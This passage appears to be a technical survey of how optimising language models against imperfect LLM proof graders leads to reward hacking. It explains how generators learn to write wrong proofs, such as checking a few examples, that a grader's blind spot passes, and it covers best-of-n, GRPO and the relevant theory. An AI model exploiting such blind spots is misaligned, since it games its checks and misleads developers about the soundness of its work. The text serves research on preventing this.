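# Over-optimisation against flawed proof graders in mathematical reasoning

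## Proof graders and the ways a model is optimised against them

A proof grader is a program, usually a large language model with a suitable prompt, that reads a mathematical proof written in ordinary prose and gives it a mark. Language models now write such proofs faster than mathematicians can read them, so developers use graders for much of the reading. A developer can also have a model (the generator) write many proofs and keep the one with the highest mark, train the generator to earn higher marks, or send each proof back for revision until the grader reports no more faults. These methods all raise the mark, but they improve the mathematics only to the extent that the grader can distinguish sound proofs from wrong ones, and graders sometimes pass wrong proofs.

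### Right answers and sound proofs

Many mathematical problems don't need a proof grader. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition, are numbers, so a short program can check a model's answer against the official one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) credit training on such final answers with improving language models' AIME results from poor to near-perfect within a year.

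Proof problems don't fit this arrangement. Some have no final answer to compare with a key. The first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for example, asks for a proof that certain digits all exceed a given bound. Others have a final answer, but getting it right is little evidence that the argument is sound. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problem that asks for all pairs of whole numbers with a certain property. The only such pair is (1, 1), which a solver can guess in a minute, but proving that no other pair works is hard.

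A model can get most final answers right while producing few or no correct proofs. In *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), seven evaluators with olympiad medals or relevant doctoral training read models' solutions to problems from the IMO shortlists. On problems with a final answer, DeepSeek R1 got 63.2% of the answers right, but none of those solutions was fully correct. OpenAI's o3-mini got 48.3% right, and 14.3% of those solutions were fully correct. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop on 200 inequality problems. Grok 3 mini gave the right answer to 71.5% of them, but a right answer with sound steps to only 6.0%. Language models checked the steps in that experiment, so the 6.0% figure includes some grading error.

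*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the gap shrinks for the best and largest models. Checking only the answer therefore misleads less often for these models, but it still doesn't verify the proof.

### A worthless proof of a true statement

One example task is to prove that n² + n is even for every positive whole number n. A sound proof fits on one line: n² + n equals n(n + 1), and one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even.

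Suppose the generator instead argues that n² + n is even for every n because its values at n = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 2, 6, 12 and 20, which are all even. The calculations are right and the conclusion is true, but the proof is invalid because it doesn't rule out an odd value at some larger n. The same method would "prove" that n² + n + 41 is always prime. That expression is prime for every n from 1 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 41 × 41.

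*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) describes models that asserted, without proof, that patterns from small cases hold in general. Mahdavi and colleagues list this fallacy as "Proof by Example", and Sheng and colleagues call it reasoning from toy cases. Their checker flagged it in 59.7% of solutions, averaged over 29 models of that period.

Suppose a proof claims that n² + n is even for every integer n but checks only one odd and one even value. One reason a grader might pass it is that the proof is missing only one sentence. Whether n² + n is even depends only on whether n is even, so the two cases are enough if the proof states this dependence. A grader that silently supplies the missing sentence will find the argument complete. One of the grading prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) guards against this with the instruction "Do not fill in gaps yourself."

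### What a grader takes in and returns

A grader always receives the problem and the proof. It may also receive a reference solution (a known correct proof) and a marking scheme (a list of what earns and loses points on that problem). *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls grading with both aids the "Full" setting and grading with neither the "Blind" setting.

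A marking scheme can be quite specific. Ma and colleagues print one for a USAMO problem about polynomials, with four checkpoints worth one, two, two and two points. It caps the mark at five out of seven if the proof of the key lemma is flawed, and it lists things that earn no points, including "specific examples only". That line gives a grader an explicit reason to reject the example-checking proof above, whereas a grader in the Blind setting has to supply the standard itself.

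Graders also differ in what they return. The simplest return pass or fail. The one in *DeepSeekMath-V2* returns 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. Ospanov and colleagues, like Ma and colleagues, use the 0-to-7 scale of the olympiads. Many graders also write an analysis, which helps when the generator has to revise its work.

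The literature has no settled name for graders. Ospanov and colleagues say "verifier", Ma and colleagues say "evaluator", and *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) uses "grader" and "judge" for the same component. "Reward model" is the usual term when the grader's mark serves as the reward in training; Shao and colleagues use their verifier in that role.

### Scores, errors and blind spots

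The grader score is the number the grader gives a proof, and true quality is whether, or how far, the proof is sound. Measuring true quality requires the best check available, either expert readers or a proof assistant such as Lean, which mechanically checks proofs written in its own formal language. Expert marks are also somewhat imprecise. When two annotators marked the 48 solutions in the dataset of Ospanov and colleagues, they gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

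An accepted error, a term from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), is a wrong proof that the grader passes. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines two rates for a pass-or-fail grader. The false positive rate is the share of wrong proofs that the grader passes, and the false negative rate is the share of sound proofs that it rejects.

The share of passed proofs that are wrong depends on how many of the generated proofs are sound, as well as on the grader's two error rates. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of sound proofs and passes 10% of wrong ones. If a generator writes 100 proofs and 50 are sound, the grader passes 45 sound proofs and 5 wrong ones. On a harder problem, where only 10 of the 100 are sound, the same grader passes 9 sound proofs and 9 wrong ones, so half of the proofs it passes are wrong.

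The rates also don't distinguish random errors from systematic ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random noise, which affects all wrong outputs with equal probability, from systematic errors, which depend on what the output contains. A blind spot is a systematic error in which the grader accepts a whole class of wrong proofs. For example, a grader may pass every example-checking proof but have a very low false positive rate at first because such proofs are rare. The false positive rate stays constant during training if errors are random, but it can rise if the grader has a blind spot, because the generator may learn to write the kind of wrong proof that the grader accepts.

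A blind spot in a grader does damage only when optimisation leads the model to exploit it, which depends partly on the optimisation method. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of models that learn to write code, describes a persistent false positive as "a standing reward for a specific wrong program", but in its experiment the amount of rewarded wrong code stayed flat through training.

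### Picking, training and revising

Best-of-n sampling does not change the generator. The generator writes n proofs of the same statement, with some randomness so that they differ. The grader scores each one, and a program keeps the proof with the highest score. If each attempt has a one-in-eight chance of finding the factorisation n(n + 1), then 16 attempts have about an 88% chance of including it, and a reliable grader will pick it out. If the grader also gives full marks to proofs that only check examples, those proofs tie with the sound one. The sound proof is then selected only by chance, and that chance falls as the batch contains more of the example-checking proofs.

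Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. A common recipe is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It runs as follows.

1. The generator writes a group of attempts at one problem. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, Qu and colleagues 16.
2. The grader scores every attempt.
3. A program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result is the attempt's advantage.
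4. An update to the generator's parameters makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage a little likelier and the text of those with a negative advantage a little less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of the step.
5. The changed generator goes on to the next problems, and the cycle repeats.

If four attempts at the n² + n task score 7, 7, 1 and 1, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is 3, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If one 7 went to the factorisation and the other to the example-checking proof, training reinforces both equally. But example-checking generalises more widely, because a model can check a few cases and declare a pattern on almost any problem, while the factorisation helps with this problem and similar ones. If all four attempts score 7, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the problem.

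In a refinement loop, the model uses the grader's comments to revise its proof. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a typical loop. The model drafts a solution and tries to improve it. The grader then checks the result step by step and writes a "bug report", which sorts faults into critical errors and gaps in justification. An optional review removes mistaken complaints, the model revises the solution, and the grader checks it again. The loop accepts a solution once it passes the grader five times out of five.

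On the n² + n task, the first bug report might be that the step from four cases to all n lacks justification. The generator may respond with the factorisation, or it may add forty more cases and the phrase "by the uniform structure of the expression". The loop still ends if the grader passes the version with more cases.

Huang and Yang argue that repetition makes their system robust because if one check misses an error, the next will probably catch it. They base this on long use of the grader and give no measured error rates. Repetition does help when misses are random. If each check independently misses a certain error one time in ten, five checks all miss it one time in 100,000. But if the grader has a blind spot for that error, five checks are no more likely to catch it than one.

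Large systems combine these methods. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained one of their generators by reinforcement learning and then ran a search that starts with 384 attempts per problem. The grader judges each proof 16 times and accepts it only if every run gives full marks. Otherwise, up to 16 of the best proofs go back with critiques for another round, for at most eight rounds, and the submission is chosen using 48 further judgements of each finalist. The system won gold at the 2026 IMO with 30 points out of 42. Its own graders and a separate jury of models had put the total at about 32. The difference came entirely from two problems where both the graders and the jury credited proofs that earned one point from the official graders. Moshkov and colleagues suspect "a shared blind spot".

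### How hard the optimisation pushes

Researchers often measure the strength of optimisation by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the optimised generator's output distribution has moved from the original one. To calculate it, they sample outputs from the optimised generator, work out how many times likelier each has become, and average the logarithms of those ratios. An unchanged generator scores zero. If only two kinds of proof existed, and training raised the share of the example-checking kind from 10% to 90%, the divergence would be about 1.76 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

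*DeepSeekMath* adds a penalty on this divergence to keep the generator close to its starting point, but Qu and colleagues leave the penalty out. The divergence is useful for comparing runs of the same method but works poorly across methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculated that picking the best of 60,000 samples produces a divergence of only about 10 nats, and found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for comparable gains.

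Gao and colleagues begin from Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Over-optimisation is the stage at which further optimisation raises the grader score but lowers true quality. Before that stage the two can rise together, so the early part of a training run is poor evidence about the later part.

Some invented figures for the n² + n task show the turn. The grader passes sound proofs and example-checking proofs and rejects everything else.

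| Out of 100 attempts | Sound | Example-checking | Other | Grader passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| After some training | 65 | 20 | 15 | 85 |
| After more training | 35 | 60 | 5 | 95 |

Training rewards only the last column. The generator gets better at mathematics between the first row and the second. Between the second and the third, it loses nearly half of its sound proofs, but a developer watching the pass rate sees it rise from 85 to 95.

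## Mathematical models of picking the best-scored proof out of n

Best-of-n sampling leaves the generator unchanged, so a mathematical model of it only has to describe how likely the highest-scoring of n proofs is to be sound. More samples give the generator more chances to write a sound proof, but also more chances to write a wrong one that the grader scores higher than the sound one.

### A rare error at the top of the scale

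Suppose 20% of the generator's proofs for a problem are correct, and the grader gives each of them 0.9. Another 0.1% are wrong in ways the grader misses, and it gives them 1.0. The remaining 79.9% are wrong and score low.

Best-of-n picks a sound proof when the batch contains at least one sound proof and no blind-spot proof. The chance that n proofs include no blind-spot proof is 0.999^n. That figure also counts the batches in which every proof scores low, which occur with probability 0.799^n. Subtracting them gives

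P(sound proof selected) = 0.999^n − 0.799^n.

| n | Sound proof selected | Blind-spot proof selected | Low-scoring proof selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% | 79.9% |
| 4 | 59% | 0.4% | 41% |
| 24 | 97% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% | almost never |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% | almost never |
| 3,000 | 5% | 95% | almost never |

The chance that the selected proof is sound peaks at n = 24. At that point, only one batch in 200 consists entirely of low-scoring proofs, so further samples can add little, but each still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a blind-spot proof. The selected proof's average grader score keeps rising, from 0.90 at n = 24 to 0.96 at n = 1,000 and 0.995 at n = 3,000.

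This grader is excellent by ordinary standards, giving a high score to only one wrong proof in 800. If the low scores are all 0.2, the correlation between score and soundness is 0.996. An auditor who read 500 randomly chosen proofs would have about a 61% chance of seeing no blind-spot proofs. Best-of-n still finds these proofs because it searches the whole batch for the highest score.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. It calls the point where over-optimisation begins the "hacking threshold", which is n = 24 in the example. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in practice, for answer accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

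*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for the chance that the selected proof is sound when the grader has a fixed set of score levels. For each level, the formula multiplies the chance that the best score in the batch is at that level by the share of proofs at that level that are sound, then adds the results. As n grows, the best score becomes almost certain to be at the top level, so the chance of success approaches the share of top-scoring proofs that are sound. In the example, that share is zero. If nine in ten of the proofs scoring 1.0 were sound, the chance of success would approach 90%, however badly the grader ranked lower-scoring proofs.

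A coarser grader would do better here. Suppose it passes every proof that would have scored 0.9 or more, and a program submits one of the passed proofs at random, or nothing if none passes. Iyengar shows that the chance of submitting a sound proof is then (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^n), where a is the chance that a sample is sound and passes, and s is the chance that it passes. With a = 0.2 and s = 0.201, the chance of submitting a sound proof rises to 99.5% as n grows and stays there. On a single problem, best-of-n with a pass-or-fail grader levels off but never gets worse, because the chance of submitting a sound proof can fall only if some wrong proofs outrank the sound ones.

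### Problems with no sound proof in the batch

On a hard problem, the generator may write no sound proof. If the grader passes each wrong proof independently with probability 5%, then at least one of 64 wrong proofs passes with probability 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. With 14 samples, the grader is already more likely than not to accept a wrong proof.

The 96% figure assumes the same error rate on every problem. Suppose instead that one hard problem in ten has a tempting wrong argument that the grader passes half the time, and that the grader passes no wrong proofs on the other nine. The average false positive rate is still 5%, but with 64 samples the grader accepts a wrong proof on only about 10% of the hard problems. The average false positive rate therefore isn't enough to predict how often best-of-n will go wrong.

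When a set of problems mixes hard ones with easier ones, drawing more samples can increase both the number of sound proofs submitted and the share of submitted proofs that are wrong. Suppose half of the generator's proofs are sound on 50 problems and none are sound on another 50, and the grader passes 90% of sound proofs and 5% of wrong ones on every problem. With one sample per problem, a program submits about 26 proofs, of which about 22 are sound and 14% are wrong. With 64 samples per problem, it submits about 98 proofs, of which about 47 are sound and 52% are wrong.

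### A bound for graders with unknown errors

In practice nobody knows the size of the blind spot in advance. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, whose framework covers the correctness of a mathematical proof, start from the average size of the grading errors instead. They compare the selected output with the output of some better generator and bound the shortfall in true quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

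shortfall ≲ C/n + √(n·ε²).

Here C is large if the original generator rarely writes what the better one would, and ε² is the mean squared grading error over the original generator's ordinary outputs. As n increases, the first term shrinks because the batch is more likely to contain a good output, but the second grows because the batch is also more likely to contain a badly misjudged one. The sum is smallest when n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3).

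In the worked example, the blind spot adds 0.001 × 1² = 0.001 to ε². Its contribution to the second term reaches 1, the full length of the scale, at n = 1,000. A batch of that size contains one blind-spot proof on average.

An upper bound can overstate the loss, so Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-n does lose about √(n·ε²). They add that developers may be unable to tell the value of n beyond which more samples make results worse, especially for a single prompt.

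The damage comes from always picking the highest-scored proof. Huang and colleagues instead propose weighting each output by how far its score exceeds a cutoff, then picking at random according to the weights. In the worked example, with a cutoff of 0.5 and all low scores below it, the sound proofs have a total weight of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and the blind-spot proofs 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. The rule therefore picks a sound proof 99.4% of the time, and a larger batch doesn't change that. But it works here only because blind-spot proofs are rare. Training can make the generator write them as often as sound ones, and the rule would then favour them at the same cutoff.

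### Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Two of them, the regressional and extremal effects, explain most of what happens in best-of-n selection.

The regressional effect arises whenever the score correlates imperfectly with quality. If the score equals quality plus random noise, the top-scoring proof probably owes part of its score to luck. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the case where quality and noise are independent and normally distributed. The selected proof's expected advantage in quality over the average is its advantage in score multiplied by Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, a proof that scores two points above the average is, on average, one point better than the average. A higher score still means higher expected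 quality, so this kind of noise reduces the gain from selection but does not reverse it.

In the extremal effect, optimisation selects outputs outside the range where score and quality rise together. In the worked example, a higher score means a better proof for all but the top-scoring 0.1% of samples. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in a grader's training data, the grader may learn to reward length without limit, and selection will then favour answers far longer than any it was trained on. This effect is harder to foresee than the regressional one because it does not appear in ordinary outputs.

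### Light and heavy tails

Even purely random errors can undo the gains from selection if very large errors are common enough. An error distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. A power law, such as one where that probability falls like 1/x³, has a heavy tail, while the normal distribution has a light one.

To illustrate the difference, suppose 20% of proofs are sound. Quality is 1 for a sound proof and 0 for a wrong one, and the score is quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table gives the share of sound proofs among those scoring at or above each threshold.

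| Score at least | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error (1/x³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4% | 65% | 67% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 65% | 33% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 65% | 23% |

To score 20, a sound proof needs an error of 19 and a wrong proof needs an error of 20. Under the normal distribution, the smaller error is enormously more likely, so nearly every proof with that score is sound. Under the power law, the two errors are almost equally likely, so the score is evidence of little except a huge error, and the share of sound proofs moves back towards the original 20%.

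El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model the measure as the goal plus an independent error and prove results for several distributions. With a normal goal and normal errors, the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring candidates fades extremely slowly. With exponential errors and a goal limited to a fixed range, the expected goal rises to a plateau. They call this a weak Goodhart's law because further optimisation neither helps nor harms. Power-law errors with the same limited goal produce the strong form, in which the expected goal rises, then falls sharply to the level it would have had without selection.

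They also derive a rough rule for how selective one can safely be when errors may have heavy tails. With a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, selecting a smaller fraction than the top 14% (about the best of seven) may already be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model a score as the sum of quality and error, and select whatever scores above a threshold. They prove two results about the average quality of what passes as the threshold rises. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, average quality returns to its level without selection, which they call "catastrophic Goodhart". If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and quality has no upper bound, average quality grows without bound.

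Both limits require the error to be independent of quality, and the reassuring one can fail without that condition. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the grader judges very good and very bad outputs perfectly but makes normally distributed errors, with mean zero and variance 4, on middling ones. Although these errors have light tails, nearly every extreme score belongs to a middling output with a large positive error, so selection can't raise quality above the middle band. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a worse case, in which the errors have the heaviest tails where quality is lowest. Strict enough selection then makes expected quality fall without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

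For proof graders, the more relevant danger is that the grader's error depends on what the proof contains. A score between 0 and 1, or between 0 and 7, has no tail in the strict sense, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score rules out the catastrophe they describe. It doesn't rule out the failure in the worked example, where the score never exceeds 1.0 but selection still ends up choosing wrong proofs almost every time because of this dependence.

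Preference graders, which predict which of two answers people would prefer, may have the same problem. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open preference graders were consistent with light tails. Gao and colleagues had nevertheless observed over-optimisation with such graders, and Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality explains it.

### The KL cost of best-of-n

The usual formula for how far best-of-n moves the output distribution is

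KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence formula can be derived by ranking all possible outputs by score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Picking the best of n multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives the formula. The divergence is 2.2 nats for n = 24 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. For large n, each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats, so a modest increase in divergence can require many more samples.

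Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the true divergence. It is nearly exact when n²δ is far below 1, where δ is the probability of the most likely single output, because the generator is then unlikely to produce the same output twice in a batch. For a generator with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

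Full-length proofs rarely repeat word for word, but tied scores also make the formula overestimate the divergence. In the worked example, which has only three score levels, the true divergence at n = 1,000 is about 4.3 nats instead of 5.9 if the program breaks ties at random. With a pass-or-fail grader that passes one proof in five, the divergence can't exceed log 5, about 1.6 nats, however large n is.

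### Fitted curves for preference scores

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as optimisation against a preference grader continues. They used GPT-3-series models that followed general written instructions. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated the score from a "gold" grader with 6 billion parameters as true quality. The gold grader labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller graders of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller graders and recorded the gold score.

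With d as the square root of the KL divergence and R as the gain in gold score, they fitted these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula doesn't hold close to d = 0, where it would make the slope infinite.

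Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. They attribute the gap between α and the slope of the grader's own score mainly to the regressional effect, and β mainly to the extremal effect. Larger graders had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. A generator with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating the curves to more capable models, which might manipulate the grader.

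### How far the grader's training data can carry optimisation

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the curves depend on the amount of data that trained the grader. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, true quality follows a normal distribution, and the grader learns from comparisons that show which of two outputs is better, sometimes with random mistakes. They prove that

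gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The symbols have these meanings:

- The gain is how far the expected true quality of the optimised output exceeds that of an ordinary output.
- σ is the standard deviation of true quality across outputs.
- K is the KL divergence, in nats, that the optimisation may spend.
- M is the number of comparisons that trained the grader.
- p is the fraction of all outputs that could serve as answers to a given prompt. A larger p means that comparisons made for one prompt are more useful for another.

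The bound combines two limits. The first is that even a perfect grader can't raise normally distributed quality by more than σ√(2K) within a divergence of K. The second comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and on average at most 2pM of those are possible answers to the current prompt. The grader has learned nothing about other answers, so it can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM random draws, which gains at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)). Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets that achieve a constant fraction of this gain, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor.

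For example, if pM is 10,000, log(1 + 2pM) is about 9.9 and the ceiling is about 4.4σ. A KL divergence above 9.9 nats can't raise it, and ten times as many comparisons would raise it to only about 4.9σ. Aouad and colleagues recommend scaling K with log(pM), since a smaller K leaves some of the grader's information unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The KL divergence for best-of-n is close to log n − 1, so the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to pM.

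The researchers used a gold grader with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained graders of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on those labels. They ran best-of-n with each trained grader on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score reached at any n. For the smallest grader with error-free labels, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M.

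The exact shape is less certain. A curve in plain log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest grader slightly better than the square-root form did. The square-root form fitted significantly better for the two larger graders with error-free labels. Because a and b were free to vary, the experiment tested how the gain grows with M but not the height of the ceiling.

In both this experiment and that of Gao and colleagues, the gold graders judged which answers people would prefer, not whether a proof was valid. Only about 8% of the training prompts used by Aouad and colleagues were mathematical. Developers therefore can't use the fitted constants to decide how many proofs to sample.

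The bound is also hard to apply directly to proofs. Soundness has a maximum, whereas the model lets quality rise indefinitely. Many proof graders are general-purpose language models with a grading prompt, so M, the number of comparisons, has no obvious value. The argument about information still applies. A grader can't reliably rank proofs that differ in ways it has never learned to judge, and a larger n supplies more such proofs without improving the grader.

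## Mathematical models of training on a grader that accepts some wrong proofs

Training, unlike best-of-n, changes how often the generator writes each kind of proof. Some mathematical models calculate the generator that training would produce if it maximised the grader score minus a penalty for drifting from the original generator. Others track how the probabilities of sound and wrong proofs change during training.

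### The best balance between score and drift

Training with a KL penalty tries to maximise the average grader score minus β times the KL divergence from the original generator. A large β makes drift expensive and a small one makes it cheap. One output distribution achieves the maximum:

new probability of a proof = original probability × exp(score/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Write a for the original distribution, p* for the one in the formula and q for any other candidate. Taking logarithms of the formula and averaging over q gives

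KL(q‖p*) = KL(q‖a) − (average score under q)/β + log Z.

Multiplying by β and rearranging shows that the quantity to be maximised equals β log Z − β·KL(q‖p*). The first term is the same for every q, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when q = p*.

The generator from the best-of-n example writes 20% sound proofs, which score 0.9, and 0.1% blind-spot proofs, which score 1.0. The rest score 0.2. Before training, it writes one blind-spot proof for every 200 sound ones, and the formula multiplies that ratio by exp(0.1/β).

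| β | exp(0.1/β) | Sound | Blind-spot | Low-scoring | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 33% | 0.2% | 66% | 0.44 | 0.05 nats |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 98% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.90 | 1.6 nats |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 96% | 3.6% | almost none | 0.90 | 1.6 nats |
| 0.02 | 148 | 57% | 43% | almost none | 0.94 | 3.2 nats |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 0.9% | 99.1% | almost none | 1.00 | 6.8 nats |

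The share of sound proofs peaks at about 98%, near β = 0.09. At β = 0.05, accepted errors make up only about 4% of the high-scoring proofs, but at β = 0.01 they make up about 99%. The average score rises by only a tenth of a point over that range.

The reversal is abrupt because a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They give 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that value, a score gap of 0.01 has the same effect as the 0.1 gap at β = 0.01.

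A pass-or-fail grader can also create such a gap if its verdicts vary from run to run, because training responds to the average verdict. If a grader passes each sound proof 90% of the time and each blind-spot proof every time, their average scores are 0.9 and 1.0, and the ratio between the two kinds of proof changes exactly as in the table.

### Equal scores

If sound and blind-spot proofs score exactly the same, the exponential factor is the same for both, so their ratio stays at 200 to 1 whatever the value of β. As β approaches zero, the optimum becomes what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the original generator's distribution restricted to the outputs that the grader accepts. In the example, 99.5% of accepted proofs are sound.

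This is reassuring only if training gets close to the optimum. Without a KL penalty, a generator that writes only sound proofs and one that writes only blind-spot proofs both get the maximum reward. With a small penalty, the filtered model scores highest among the generators that get the maximum reward, but a real network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly. Among the distributions the network can represent, one with a higher pass rate scores better whenever the gain in pass rate exceeds β times the extra KL divergence.

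Suppose the network can reach two distributions. Distribution A passes 93% of the time and keeps the original 200-to-1 ratio, while distribution B passes 98% of the time, always with a blind-spot proof. Their divergences from the original generator are about 1.25 and 6.68 nats, so B scores higher on the objective when β is below 0.05/5.42, or about 0.009. Dymetman expects a falling β to push real generators similarly towards a few accepted outputs, though the argument doesn't establish whether those outputs are sound.

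### Random errors slow training down

A more optimistic result comes from Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*. They group the generator's attempts at one problem into modes, meaning recurring lines of argument, and assume that the grader has the same false positive rate for every wrong mode. Under GRPO, the share w of attempts that are wrong then follows

dw/dt = −η · J · w²(1 − w)²/σ.

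Here η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the grader's verdicts, and J is the share of sound proofs that the grader passes minus the share of wrong proofs that it passes. Only J can be negative, so its sign determines the direction of change. If J is above zero, wrong attempts disappear, and grading errors affect only how long that takes. Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate". When they added random errors to the rewards of a model learning to write Python code, accuracy rose for positive J and fell for negative J, as the equation predicts.

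Other coding experiments are consistent with this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), random false positives were raised from 5% to 50% while random false negatives stayed at 5%. The peak test score fell only from 0.892 to 0.878, although each score comes from a single run. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* uses the model of Rad and colleagues to explain why wrong code that earned reward did not spread in its experiments. Its test suites were too lenient, but they still passed correct programs more often than wrong ones.

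A blind spot violates the assumption that the error rate is the same for all wrong proofs. In the example above, only one wrong proof in 800 gets a high score. A grader that passed only high-scoring proofs would have a J of about 0.999, and the equation would predict nearly perfect learning. But that grader would pass every blind-spot proof, just as it would pass every sound one.

Rad and colleagues find that when several modes have equal rewards, the one with the highest initial probability gradually displaces the others. Their equations depend only on the rewards, so this also applies to a blind-spot mode that always passes. If the generator writes sound proofs by a single method 20% of the time, that method displaces a blind spot that starts at 0.1%. The outcome can differ on a harder problem. Suppose three sound methods start at 4% each and a tempting wrong argument that always passes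 starts at 5%. The wrong argument displaces all three because it is the largest single mode, even though sound proofs are initially more than twice as common.

### How the share of accepted errors changes

Moya and colleagues drop the separate modes and derive an equation for the balance between sound proofs and accepted errors in any generator with adjustable parameters. They assume a fixed pass-or-fail grader that never rejects a sound proof. Every output is then a sound proof (G), an accepted error (H) or a rejected attempt (N). The pass rate is p = p_G + p_H, where p_G and p_H are the probabilities of G and H. The share of passed proofs that are wrong is q = p_H/p.

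They model training as gradient flow, in which the parameters move continuously in the direction g that raises the pass rate fastest. The pass rate can therefore never fall, but q can rise or fall, and q rises exactly when the log-odds z = log(p_H/p_G) rise.

For each group, let s be the gradient of the group's log-probability, which points in the direction in parameter space that raises that probability fastest.

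1. The gradient of z is s_H − s_G, so dz/dt = (s_H − s_G)·g.
2. The pass rate is the sum of p_G and p_H, so g = p[(1 − q)s_G + q s_H].
3. The three probabilities add up to 1, so g also equals −(1 − p)s_N.
4. Adding (1 − p) times the expression in step 2 to p times the one in step 3 gives g = p(1 − p)[(1 − q)s_G + q s_H − s_N].
5. Putting this into step 1 gives the result:

dz/dt = p(1 − p)[(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q|s_H − s_G|²].

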